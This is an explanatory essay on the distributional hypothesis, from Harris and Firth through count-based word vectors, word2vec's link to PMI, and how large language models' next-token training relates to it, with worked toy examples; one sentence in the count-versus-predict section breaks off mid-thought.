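# Distributional Semantics, Large Language Models and Cognitive Linguistics

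## What the distributional hypothesis says

Distributional semantics is an approach to meaning, used in linguistics, computer science and psychology, that starts from the contexts in which words occur. It rests on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists developed the idea in the 1950s, and it is now the usual explanation for why a computer can usefully represent a word as a list of numbers (a word vector). Many people extend this explanation to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are first trained to predict the next piece of text. Some psychologists have also argued that people build part of their word meanings from the sentences in which they meet the words.

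A corpus is a body of text or transcribed speech that a researcher uses as data, such as ten years of a newspaper or transcripts of parents talking to toddlers. A context of a word is the language around one of its occurrences. The researcher decides how much of that language to include, which may be two words on either side, the sentence, or sometimes the whole document. A word's distribution is the set of all contexts in which it occurs.

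*Cat* and *dog* both fit the gaps in "The ___ is asleep on the sofa", "We took the ___ to the vet" and "Have you fed the ___?", while *carburettor*, also a noun, fits none of them. *Dog* fits "The ___ barked all night", but *cat* hardly does. The distributions of *cat* and *dog* therefore overlap a great deal but not completely, and an English speaker would describe their meanings in roughly the same way. Somebody who knew no English but could compare a few million English sentences could find out that *cat* and *dog* belong together and that both are closer to *hamster* than to *carburettor*, but would still not know what a cat is.

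### One hypothesis, several wordings

A more careful wording comes from the linguist Alessandro Lenci. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, makes the degree of similarity in meaning between two expressions A and B "a function of the similarity of the linguistic contexts" where the two can appear. In symbols:

sim_meaning(A, B) = f(sim_context(A, B))

Here f is a function that maps the similarity of two expressions' contexts to the similarity of their meanings, presumably so that more similar contexts go with more similar meanings. The formula compares pairs of expressions and does not assign a meaning to any single word. It also concerns the contexts in which an expression *can* appear, whereas a corpus contains only those in which it did appear, so anyone who tests the hypothesis has to assume that the corpus is a fair sample. The formula does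 not establish whether similar contexts make meanings similar or similar meanings lead speakers to use words in similar contexts.

Other authors have put the idea more loosely, and not always in the same direction. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes Rubenstein and Goodenough, who wrote in 1965 that words "similar in meaning occur in similar contexts", and Pantel, who wrote in 2005 that words in the same contexts "tend to have similar meanings". A researcher who wants to read meanings off a corpus needs Pantel's version, because it goes from context to meaning. The difference matters for opposites. *Hot* and *cold* fit most of the same contexts, which is consistent with Rubenstein and Goodenough's claim but is a problem for Pantel's, unless opposites count as similar.

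Sahlgren calls the hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation", because it leaves open both which contexts to count and which kind of similarity to expect. The vagueness about similarity does not worry him much, since people asked to rate how alike two words are in meaning do so quickly, without asking for a definition, and largely agree with one another. This is decent evidence that speakers have a broad notion of similarity, but it does not show that this notion is enough for every purpose.

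He takes his proposal about contexts from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures founded structuralism. Words that occur together, like *wolf* and *hungry* in "the wolf is hungry", stand in a syntagmatic relation. Words that could replace each other, like *hungry* and *thirsty* in the same sentence, stand in a paradigmatic relation. A model that records which words occur together will therefore pick up syntagmatic relations, such as the one between *dog* and *bark*, and a model that records which words share neighbours will pick up paradigmatic ones, such as the one between *cat* and *dog*.

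Saussure also explains why someone might think that relations between words could amount to meaning. He holds that a word gets its value only from its differences from the other words in the language. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat. Sahlgren concludes that, under the assumptions of the distributional tradition, distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. Someone who thinks that knowing the word *sheep* includes being able to pick out a sheep in a field has no reason to accept those assumptions.

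### Harris: a procedure for linguists

Researchers most often trace the distributional hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris (1909–1992), though Lenci and Sahlgren point out in *Distributional Semantics* that he never stated it. Harris belonged to the American structuralists, who hoped to make linguistics an empirical science independent of psychology. In 1951 he proposed a procedure for identifying every unit of a language, from sounds upward, by its distribution alone.

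Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of an element as "the sum of all its environments". An element's environment consists of the other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in its particular position. He held that a description of a language in these terms is complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning".

For example, Harris uses distribution to decide whether *persist* and *person* each divide into two morphemes, the smallest units that a grammar combines, since meaning gives little help. The pieces of *persist* recur in *consist*, *resist*, *pertain*, *contain* and *retain*, and these words behave alike in sentences, while *person* belongs to no such group. So Harris counts two morphemes in *persist* and one in *person*. To find the boundaries between morphemes, he takes an utterance, gathers others that begin with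 the same sound, and counts how many different sounds come next. He does the same for the first two sounds, then the first three, and so on, and marks a tentative boundary wherever the count is higher than at the neighbouring positions. The results need correction afterwards, but no step requires knowing what the utterance means.

Harris brings in word meaning late, as something the procedure can help to measure. Not every adjective occurs with every noun, and people ordinarily explain this by saying that some combinations make no sense. Harris instead uses these restrictions as evidence about meaning. He observes that when A and B seem to differ more in meaning than A and C, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. In his words, "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

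His example is *oculist*, an old word for an eye specialist. As one collects more utterances, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* turn out to have almost the same environments. The exceptions are sentences like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name", which would be pointless with the same word twice. *Lawyer* is different. "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years" is a natural sentence, and its counterpart with *lawyer* is one that hardly anybody utters. Harris is careful to add that the *lawyer* sentence might well be true of somebody. What counts is how frequent such environments are with each word, or whether speakers offer *lawyer* when a linguist asks them to fill the gap with any word they like. (The linguist must not ask for words with the same meaning, since that would bring meaning back in.) From comparisons like these Harris derives a scale:

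| Environments of A and B | Harris's verdict | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical throughout | Free variants | two pronunciations of *economics* |
| Almost identical, except chiefly in sentences that contain both | Synonyms | *oculist*, *eye-doctor* |
| Partly shared | Different meanings, roughly in proportion to the difference in environments | *oculist*, *lawyer* |
| Never shared | Different grammatical classes | none |

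Harris's claim is more modest than its later reputation suggests. He qualifies it with "often" and "roughly", and he denies that one can fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it. He also notes in a footnote that the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the *oculist* pair to him, did not believe that differences of meaning have distributional correlates.

Harris says the structure exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. He treats whether it also exists in speakers' heads as a separate factual question, which distributional analysis does not directly investigate. Suppose that, before logicians coined *analyticity*, a linguist's English data contained *analytic*, *periodic*, *periodicity* and *simplicity*. The linguist could state how *-ic* relates to *-ity* and so predict the new word. A successful prediction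 would show only that speakers had this habit when they coined the word, because they may have formed the habit on the spot.

Lenci therefore calls Harris a strong anti-psychologist. This is right about his method, though his 1954 article leaves a little more room for psychology. Harris compares the speaker's position to the linguist's, since both have heard many utterances and noticed partial similarities among them. He expects most of the major structural features to appear in speakers' habits, but his method does not depend on this.

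Harris later gave a principled reason for leaving minds out. He argued in 1991 that only language can describe language, because any symbols a grammarian uses must eventually be defined in ordinary words. Lenci and Sahlgren infer from this that the information in language cannot be an encoding of some earlier mental representation, and they consider the argument strong. It seems weaker than that, because our inability to state a thought without words does not show that no thought came before the words.

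### Firth: words in company, people in situations

The widely quoted sentence "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from J. R. Firth (1890–1960), not Harris. Firth, the first holder of a chair in general linguistics in Britain, wrote it in a 1957 synopsis of his theory. Language Log's *Back to Bacon* (2024) compares it with an old legal maxim, *noscitur a sociis*, under which words that appear together in a statute are interpreted in light of one another.

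Firth used "company" to mean collocation, the habitual occurrence of particular words together. For example, *hermetically* seldom appears without *sealed* (the example is Sahlgren's), so either word raises an expectation of the other. Firth considered this expectation one part of what the words mean. In *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, Firth (1957) treats meaning as "a complex of contextual relations" and divides it among phonetics, grammar, lexicography and semantics.

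These relations include those of the "context of situation", a notion that Firth took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski and made more abstract. It covers the participants, what they say and do, the relevant objects around them and the effects of their words. The words are one part of the situation, and Firth insists that the rest is more than a backdrop. His student T. F. Mitchell applied the notion to the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, relating the language of buying and selling to the place, to what the participants were doing, and to their trades, attitudes and social origins. Linguistic DNA's *A theoretical background to distributional methods (pt. 1 of 2)* outlines a history by Dirk Geeraerts that follows the line from Malinowski through Firth to Michael Halliday and the British corpus linguists.

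Firth, like Harris, saw little use for inner mental states in linguistics. He argued that we know so little about the mind that linguists should drop the division between thought and word and study whole people acting among other people. The two disagreed on nearly everything else, although language technology textbooks routinely cite them together in support of a single theory. Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read both closely in *What company do words keep?* and found that they held different theories.

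Harris treated a language as one self-contained system and assumed that a community, or at least a single speaker, is consistent enough for linguists to describe it that way. The sociolinguist William Labov later found that most individual New Yorkers were too inconsistent in their own speech for this assumption to hold. Firth, who wrote the best-known slogan of distributional semantics, rejected the idea of one system for a whole language. He preferred to study "restricted languages", such as those of science, sport or commerce, which people switch between as their social roles change. He used the term "contextual distribution" as early as 1935, but Brunila and LaViolette show that by 1957 he considered distribution useful yet inadequate as the main principle of a theory.

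According to Brunila and LaViolette, the influential word-vector models of the 1990s generally did not cite Harris or Firth, and citations to them multiplied only in the 2010s, after a new generation of vectors had succeeded. Researchers seem to have adopted the two as predecessors afterwards rather than built on their work, though ideas can spread without being cited. In practice, Harris's conception of context prevailed, since these programs learn from the words around a word. By Firth's standards, this captures one mode of meaning among several. Brunila and LaViolette think engineers could come closer to Firth's conception by dividing their corpora by date, place or community, or by representing speakers and circumstances in the same space as words.

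Authors who want a philosophical precursor for the distributional hypothesis usually cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that in a large class of cases, "though not for all", a word's meaning "is its use in the language". Lenci and Sahlgren stress that he was attacking the idea that words are names for things, not proposing a theory of his own. Firth referred to the book in a footnote to his famous paragraph, but Language Log points out that the passages he cited concern general questions about meaning and games. For Wittgenstein, using a word includes giving orders and playing games with it, so his remark supports Firth's emphasis on the situations in which words are used at least as well as it supports counting neighbouring words.

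### Miller and Charles: from method to mind

For some decades after the 1950s, the hypothesis had little support among theorists of language. Chomsky and his followers looked for the source of linguistic structure in an innate faculty and dismissed corpus statistics as evidence. Philosophers and logicians who analysed meaning in terms of truth conditions also had no use for it, since one cannot work out when a sentence is true from a list of neighbouring words. The hypothesis survived among corpus linguists and dictionary makers, who routinely studied words in many contexts, and it came back when computational linguists returned to statistical methods in the late 1980s.

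Around the same time, the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles extended the idea from the distributions a linguist compiles, as in Harris's work, to the knowledge a learner acquires. *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity* (Miller and Charles 1991) starts from the assumption that "people learn how to use words by observing how words are used". It proposes that every encounter with a word in context contributes to a "contextual representation" of it in the mind. Someone who has met *oculist* thirty times need not recall any of those sentences, but has formed a generalization about the kind of sentence in which the word belongs, including its grammar, its likely topics and its slightly dated tone.

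To test the link with meaning, Miller and Charles asked people to rate the similarity in meaning of pairs of nouns, which ranged from very similar to very dissimilar. They measured similarity of context with a sorting task, in which people had to tell apart the sentence contexts of the two nouns. People did worse at this when the nouns were closer in meaning, and the relation was nearly linear in two separate corpora of sentences. They limit the conclusion to averages, and to words of the same language from the same syntactic and semantic categories.

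The result is good evidence that meaning and context go together, but weaker evidence for the contextual representation. The same line would appear if people acquired meanings in some quite different way, say by seeing and handling things, and then used words accordingly. Lenci notes that Miller and Charles allowed for a broad sense of context that includes the non-linguistic surroundings as well as the neighbouring words. In that sense, their proposal is closer to Firth's view than to most of the computer models that people have since built in its name.

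### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Lenci distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The weak distributional hypothesis holds that a word's distribution correlates with its meaning and is therefore evidence about it. On this view, meaning, whatever it is, limits how a word can combine with others, so an analyst can infer the meaning from the combinations.

Lenci's example is Beth Levin's 1993 classification of English verbs. One can say "Kim broke the window" or "The window broke", and "Kim hit the window" but not "The window hit". Levin groups verbs by which alternations of this kind they allow, then looks in each group for the element of meaning that would explain the pattern. For *break*, *crack* and *shatter*, it is a change of state in the object. A linguist can use this method without believing that hearing "The window broke" gave *break* its meaning.

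According to the strong distributional hypothesis, encounters with a word in context help to form its meaning in the mind, and what the learner abstracts from them is part of that meaning. For example, English speakers tend to use the verb *cause* with bad events, such as accidents, delays and offence, and seldom with good ones, such as delight, although the idea of bringing something about is not itself unpleasant. Onnis and colleagues, whose experiments Lenci reports, found that this tendency affects what people expect while they process a sentence, and concluded that the verb's habitual contexts have shaped its meaning. A defender of the weak hypothesis could reply that *cause* already had a negative connotation and that speakers choose contexts to suit it. But a learner would still have to acquire that connotation, and would get it from sentences containing the verb rather than from watching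 one thing bring about another.

Neither version entails that the mind starts as a blank slate. Some psychologists think that young children work out what a new verb means partly from the kinds of sentence it occurs in, which is very close to the distributional idea. Many of them also believe that children can do this only because they are born with expectations about how sentence structure relates to meaning. Lenci considers the two ideas consistent. The strong hypothesis is also compatible with other sources of meaning, since it gives distribution only a partial role, and Lenci defends it only as a partial account.

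Much of the later dispute about distributional semantics depends on which of the two hypotheses is meant. The weak one is enough to explain why a word-vector program sorts synonyms correctly, so the program's success cannot by itself establish the strong one. The objection that text contains no sights or sounds does not affect the weak hypothesis, and it refutes the strong one only in its extreme form, which holds that text supplies everything. Cognitive linguistics is a family of theories that treat meaning as conceptualization, the way a speaker mentally construes a thing or situation, and grammar as something people learn from use with general mental abilities. Its adherents can easily accept the weak hypothesis, but by Lenci's account they have mostly resisted the strong one, because they think conceptualization, rooted in perception and action, explains the distributions.

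## How word vectors are computed from text

If a word's distribution is evidence about its meaning, as the weak hypothesis holds, somebody still has to gather that evidence and put it in a form that a computer can compare. Distributional models do this job. Such a model takes a corpus and computes a vector for each word, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Words with similar contexts end up at nearby points. The classic models produce static vectors, meaning one vector per word whatever the sentence, so the *mouse* that eats cheese shares its numbers with the *mouse* on a desk. (Large language models compute a fresh vector for each occurrence.)

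Researchers compute word vectors in two ways. In the older method, a program counts how often words occur near each other and then adjusts the counts. In the newer one, researchers train a small neural network to predict which words occur near each other, then use its learned weights as the vectors. The two methods have much more in common than supporters of either assumed around 2014, when they seemed to be rivals.

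### Counting

The counting method comes from document search. *Distributional Models of Word Meaning* (Lenci, 2018) traces it to a 1975 model by Gerard Salton and colleagues, who represented a collection of documents as a table with a row for each word and a column for each document. The analyst chooses what to treat as a context, counts how often each word occurs in each context, weights the counts, usually compresses the table, and compares the rows, which are the word vectors.

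The most common context is a window of a few words on either side of the target word. In "We took the dog to the vet", a window of three words makes *vet* a context of *dog*. Analysts usually skip *the*, *to* and other very frequent grammatical words because they occur near almost every word. A plain window also ignores word order and grammar, treating the surrounding words as a "bag of words". Harris used this phrase in his 1954 article, where he insisted that language is not merely a bag of words.

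Suppose that a tiny corpus contains 32 co-occurrences of the targets *cat*, *dog* and *car* with the context words *vet*, *buy* and *drive*:

| | vet | buy | drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| car | 0 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Each row is already a vector: *cat* is (4, 4, 0), *dog* is (4, 2, 2) and *car* is (0, 2, 14). The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

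cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the dot product by both lengths removes the effect of word frequency, so a rare word and a common word that occur in the same contexts in the same proportions have a cosine of 1. Two words that share no contexts have a cosine of 0.

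On the raw counts, *cat* and *dog* have a cosine of 0.87. *Dog* and *car* reach 0.46, which seems high for such different things. Their dot product is 4×0 + 2×2 + 2×14 = 32, and 28 of that comes from *drive*. *Drive* appears twice near *dog* mainly because it is frequent in this corpus, though some people do drive their dogs to the vet.

Real corpora have the same problem on a larger scale, because a few words are extremely common and most are very rare. Analysts therefore replace each count with a measure of how surprising it is. The most common measure builds on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two items occur together than chance would predict:

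PMI(w, c) = log ( P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) )

Here P(w, c) is the share of all co-occurrences that pair word w with context c, and P(w) and P(c) are the shares that involve each of them. *Cat* is in 8 of the 32 co-occurrences and *vet* is in 8, so if the two were independent they would co-occur 8 × 8 / 32 = 2 times. They co-occur 4 times, twice as often as expected by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. *Dog* and *buy* co-occur exactly as often as expected by chance, which gives 0. *Dog* and *drive* would co-occur 4 times by chance but do so only twice, which gives −1.

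Most analysts then set the negative values to zero, a variant called positive PMI. This is practical because a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, and most pairs never occur. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), also give a psychological reason. People can easily name things that go with *Canada*, such as *snow*, but struggle to name things that do not, such as *desert*. They acknowledge an exception for grammar, where absences are informative. Verbs, for example, hardly ever follow *the* or *a*.

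After this step the vectors are:

| | vet | buy | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The cosine of *cat* and *dog* is now 0.71, and that of *dog* and *car* has fallen from 0.46 to 0. The weighting has removed an overlap that came from the frequency of *drive*. It has also removed some real information, because the vectors no longer reflect the two car trips with the dog. PMI also exaggerates rare events, though the toy corpus is too small to show this. If two words each occur only once among a million co-occurrences, and they occur together, their base-2 PMI is about 20, even if they appeared together by chance.

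### Compressing the table

A realistic table is enormous. *Don't count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski 2014) used the 300,000 most frequent words of its corpus as both targets and contexts, which makes 90 billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Lenci points out two other drawbacks of such vectors. Each context counts as a separate feature, although many contexts, such as *vet* and *veterinarian*, are nearly interchangeable. The vectors also have gaps wherever a possible combination does not occur in the corpus.

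The standard remedy is singular value decomposition (SVD), a procedure from linear algebra that rewrites any table M as a product of three:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are new dimensions, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. Σ holds a singular value for each dimension, which measures how much of the variation in the table that dimension accounts for. The analyst keeps only the dimensions with the largest singular values, typically 100 to 300 of them. The result approximates the table with the smallest total squared error possible for that number of dimensions.

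The toy table has three singular values, 1.62, 0.81 and 0.62. Dropping the smallest leaves two dimensions, one that mixes *vet* (with weight 0.85) and *buy* (0.53) and one that consists of *drive* alone. *Cat* becomes (1.38, 0), *dog* (0.85, 0) and *car* (0, 0.81). Multiplying the reduced tables back together changes the cell for *dog* and *buy* from 0 to 0.45. The compression has in effect added a link between *dog* and *buy*, because *cat* goes with *buy* and shares *vet* with *dog*.

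The guess is good here, but the same step also raised the cosine of *cat* and *dog* to exactly 1, erasing every difference between them. Too few dimensions blur words together, while too many preserve chance patterns in the corpus. The new dimensions are also harder to interpret, since a column for *vet* has an obvious meaning but the 73rd dimension of a compressed space usually has none that anyone can name.

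The best-known use of this technique is latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais presented in 1997 as both a computer method and a theory of how people learn word meanings. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, weights the counts to favour words concentrated in few documents (a purpose similar to that of PMI), and applies SVD. However, compression does not always improve results. Among the counting models that Baroni and colleagues compared, the one that performed best on average kept all 300,000 dimensions.

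### Which contexts to count

The choice of context changes what kind of closeness the vectors measure. Linguists distinguish strict similarity from relatedness. Similar things share many properties, like cars and vans, while relatedness also covers things that belong to the same situations, like cars and drivers. According to Lenci, models that count words by document tend to place words on the same topic close together, such as *car* and *race*, while models that count neighbouring words tend to do this with pairs like *car* and *van*.

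Among models that use a context window, narrow windows favour similarity and wide ones favour relatedness. The two words next to *violin* are mostly its grammatical partners, as in "play the violin" or "a violin string". *Guitar* has the same partners, so a narrow window places the two words close together. A window of ten words in either direction also includes *concert*, *orchestra* and *composer*, which are just as likely to occur near *music*, so *violin* comes out close to *music*.

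A third kind of context uses grammar. In "You shall know a word", *word* is the direct object of *know*, so a syntactic model records the context of *know* as the pair (object, *word*) instead of just *word*. Like narrow windows, such contexts favour similarity. But they require parsing the whole corpus, and Lenci regards it as an open question whether the extra information improves on a simple window, since the answer depends heavily on the task.

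No theory determines the right window, so researchers choose one by trial. The vagueness that Sahlgren found in the hypothesis becomes a practical problem here, because a claim that two words are similar in a model is incomplete without the model's definition of a context. No choice of window cleanly separates the two kinds of closeness, either. In one model Lenci uses as an example, the nearest neighbours of *car* include *truck* and *jeep* but also *garage*, *windshield* and *drove*, and the nearest neighbour of *smart* is *dumb*.

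### Predicting

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that computes word vectors without building the table. It comes in two versions. Continuous bag of words (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

Skip-gram gives every word w two vectors, one for its role as target and one for its role as context, and both start out random. In its basic form, it defines the probability of seeing context c near word w as

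P(c | w) = exp(c · w) / Σ exp(c′ · w)

where the sum runs over every context word c′ in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the contexts in the corpus as probable as possible. The trouble is the sum, which the program would have to recompute over hundreds of thousands of words for each word it reads. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the prediction with an easier exercise, negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell real pairs from made-up ones. Their account of it was terse enough that Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, wrote a separate note to work out the reasoning behind a single equation.

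For each real pair of a word w and a context c, the program draws k random context words and tries to maximize

log σ(w · c) + k · E[log σ(−w · c′)]

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which here is the model's estimate of the probability that the pair is real. The first term is higher when this estimate is high for the real pair, and the second is higher when the estimates are low for pairs with a random word c′, averaged over the draws (E stands for the average). When the program processes "took the dog to the vet", it moves the target vector of *dog* and the context vector of *vet* slightly towards each other, and moves *dog* away from randomly drawn words such as *parliament* and *seventeen*. After billions of these updates, *cat* and *dog* should lie close together, because both have been moved towards the same context vectors. Levy and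 Goldberg find this explanation intuitive but know of no formal proof.

### What the prediction amounts to

Nothing in this procedure mentions PMI, yet Levy and Goldberg showed that PMI is what it aims at. Their argument takes one pair at a time. Write x for the dot product w · c. Suppose that the pair occurs *a* times in the corpus and that random drawing produces it, as a fake, *b* times. The pair's contribution to the total is then

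a · log σ(x) + b · log σ(−x)

and this is largest when σ(x) equals a / (a + b), the actual proportion of real cases. That happens when x = log(a / b). The number of fakes *b* is k times the number of meetings that chance predicts, because the program draws contexts in proportion to their frequency. So a / b is the ratio inside the PMI formula divided by k, and the best value is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

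In the toy corpus, *cat* and *vet* occur together 4 times, and one random draw per real pair produces 2 fake *cat*–*vet* pairs by chance. The best dot product is then log(4 / 2), which is their PMI. With five draws there are 10 fake pairs, and the best dot product drops to log(4 / 10). The same holds for every pair, so training word2vec amounts to finding two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the entire table of PMI values, shifted down by a constant. Applying SVD to a PMI table does a similar factorization. Word2vec implicitly factorizes a table that computational linguists had already been using for more than twenty years.

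The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which is possible only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table perfectly. Real models never do. Levy and Goldberg used at most 1,000 dimensions for 189,533 words, so some dot products had to be wrong. Word2vec makes larger errors on rare pairs and smaller ones on frequent pairs, while SVD gives errors in all cells equal weight.

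On two sets of human similarity ratings, the best SVD vectors did slightly better than the best word2vec vectors. On a set of grammatical analogies (*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?), word2vec was correct on 63% and SVD on 45%. Closeness to the theoretical optimum did not predict success. The uncompressed shifted positive PMI table came within 0.0001% of the optimum, while word2vec with 1,000 dimensions was 6% to 7% away, but the table was correct on only 47% of the same analogies.

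Later work explains where word2vec actually ends up. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve exactly. The solution is again a compressed table, but the table is slightly different. Each cell holds

(observed − expected) / ½(observed + expected)

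where "observed" is how often the pair occurs and "expected" is how often chance would produce it. For moderate associations this is almost the same as PMI. *Cat* and *vet*, with 4 observed and 2 expected, get 0.67, while their PMI in natural logarithms is 0.69. For pairs that never meet, however, the value is −2, where PMI gives minus infinity. SVD on a PMI table wastes its few dimensions on getting those huge negative numbers right, and Karkada and colleagues avoid this because their numbers cannot go below −2.

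They trained each method on 2 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions:

| Method | Analogies correct | Correlation with human ratings (MEN test) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.74 |
| SVD of the new table | 66.3% | 0.76 |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.74 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.45 |

The 2014 result is mathematically correct, but the gap between 8.4% and 68.0% shows how far it falls short as a description of the vectors people use. The gap between 66.3% and 68.0% suggests that the new description is nearly right. The new description relies on simplifications, mainly that each word has the same vector as target and as context, and that the program weights word pairs in a convenient way. Karkada and colleagues checked that the simplified program and the real one learn very similar dimensions.

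The solution also shows that the model learns its dimensions one at a time, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation. In Wikipedia, the words closest to the first dimension are names such as *Jones*, *Scott* and *Frank*, which suggests biography. The second dimension is about government (*council*, *established*, *republic*) and the third about geography (*adjacent*, *located*, *road*). Around the hundredth dimension, the lists of words stop making sense to a human reader. A model with fewer dimensions therefore has the same leading features as a larger one but lacks the later ones.

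### Counting against prediction

Baroni and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of the two families. From a corpus of 2.8 billion words, they built 36 counting models with different windows, weightings and compression methods, and 48 prediction models with the CBOW version of word2vec. They tested every model on 14 benchmarks covering similarity ratings, synonym questions, sorting nouns into categories, the typical subjects and objects of verbs, and analogies.

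Prediction models did better than counting models on nearly every test. On the 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, the best prediction model scored 91% and the best counting model 76%. On analogies the scores were 68% and 49%. The two were about even only on the typical subjects and objects of verbs. Prediction models were also much less sensitive to bad settings. On a classic set of similarity ratings, the worst prediction model still had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.11 for the worst counting model. The three researchers had long worked with counting models and had privately hoped that the excitement about prediction was hype, which makes their conclusion more credible.

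Some of Baroni and colleagues' own evidence, though, suggests that the details of a model matter at least as much as the family it belongs to. Another set of prediction vectors, which Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston had trained for two months on Wikipedia, did so badly that Baroni and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion had they tested only those. And a counting model held the record on the TOEFL questions, 100%, after its makers had searched very thoroughly for the best settings.

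Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) argued in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that much of word2vec's advantage comes from design choices and settings unrelated to prediction itself. For example, the program discards many occurrences of very frequent words. It also varies the window size at random, which gives more weight to near neighbours, and draws its random words from a flattened frequency distribution, so that rare words come up more often than they otherwise would. When Levy and colleagues applied equivalent adjustments to counting models, those models gained about as much, and the remaining differences between the two kinds of model were mostly local or insignificant.

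The reply seems to me the better explanation of the original gap,

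## How far large language models rest on the hypothesis

Writers often describe a large language model as distributional semantics on a much larger scale. They may mean that developers fit the models to the distributions of words in text, that the models represent only those distributions, or that the distributional hypothesis explains what the models can do. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A model that learned only from word distributions might still represent grammatical structure, and a model that represented only distributions might owe most of its abilities to its architecture or size.

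### Predicting the next token

Large language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*carburettor* might take up three). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads text and at every position gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then checks which token really came next and calculates a penalty, the loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log Q(xᵢ | cᵢ)

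Here cᵢ is the text before position i, xᵢ is the token that follows it, Q is the probability the model gives that token, and N is the number of positions. Suppose the text so far is "We took the dog to the" and the next word is *vet*. A model that gives *vet* a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at this position, and one that gives it one hundredth has a loss of 4.6. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

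The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If "We took the dog to the" occurs four times, followed by *vet* three times and by *park* once, the best prediction is 75% for *vet* and 25% for *park*, with an average loss of 0.56. A model that gives each word 50% does worse (0.69). One that gives *vet* 99% and *park* 1% does much worse (1.16), because its loss on the single *park* is so large. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) even treats natural language as a set of such next-token distributions, one for each context.

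Mickus's *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (2024) connects this objective with structuralist linguistics. Given "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", a good model should spread its probability over the days of the week and give almost none to *the* or *carburettor*. Its output is therefore a weighted list of words in Saussure's paradigmatic relation, the kind of set that Harris tried to find by substitution. Words belong to the model's list to varying degrees, whereas Harris treated membership as all or nothing.

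Mickus calls a model distributional if it produces a distribution of terms for a given context, derives that distribution from a corpus, and can apply it beyond that corpus. The CBOW version of word2vec and every pretrained language model fit this definition, so there is little to dispute in the training claim when it is about pretraining.

### The link to word vectors

The similarity to word2vec goes beyond a shared interest in contexts. *Stolen Probability* (2020) sets out the last step of a neural language model, in which the network has turned the preceding text c into a single context vector h(c). The model also has an output vector w for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product of the two vectors (some models add a constant for each token) and turns the scores into probabilities:

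Q(w | c) = exp(w · h(c)) / Σ exp(w′ · h(c))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Basic skip-gram uses the same formula with the roles exchanged, since it predicts the context from the word. Taking logarithms gives

w · h(c) = log Q(w | c) + Z(c)

where Z(c) is the logarithm of the sum. It has the same value for every candidate word in a given context, so it does not affect which words come out as likely. At the optimum, Q equals the true probability p(w | c). PMI(w, c) is the logarithm of p(w | c) / p(w), so the optimal score is

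w · h(c) = PMI(w, c) + log p(w) + Z(c)

The corresponding result for word2vec was w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k. Both models learn vectors whose dot products contain PMI, but the language model's score also contains log p(w), because it has to predict frequent words more often. In word2vec this term cancels out because the program draws its fake pairs in proportion to word frequency.

The toy corpus from the previous section illustrates the sum. *Cat* takes part in a quarter of all co-occurrences, and its PMI with *vet* is 1 in base 2, so *vet* doubles the probability of *cat* to one half. This matches the counts, in which *cat* accounts for 4 of the 8 co-occurrences of *vet*.

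PMI estimates can also be turned into a working language model. *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling* (2016) used word2vec's negative sampling to estimate the PMI between a word and the text before it, multiplied the result by the word's overall frequency, and rescaled the products to sum to one. The attraction, as *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) explains, was that training took less computation, as it had with word2vec.

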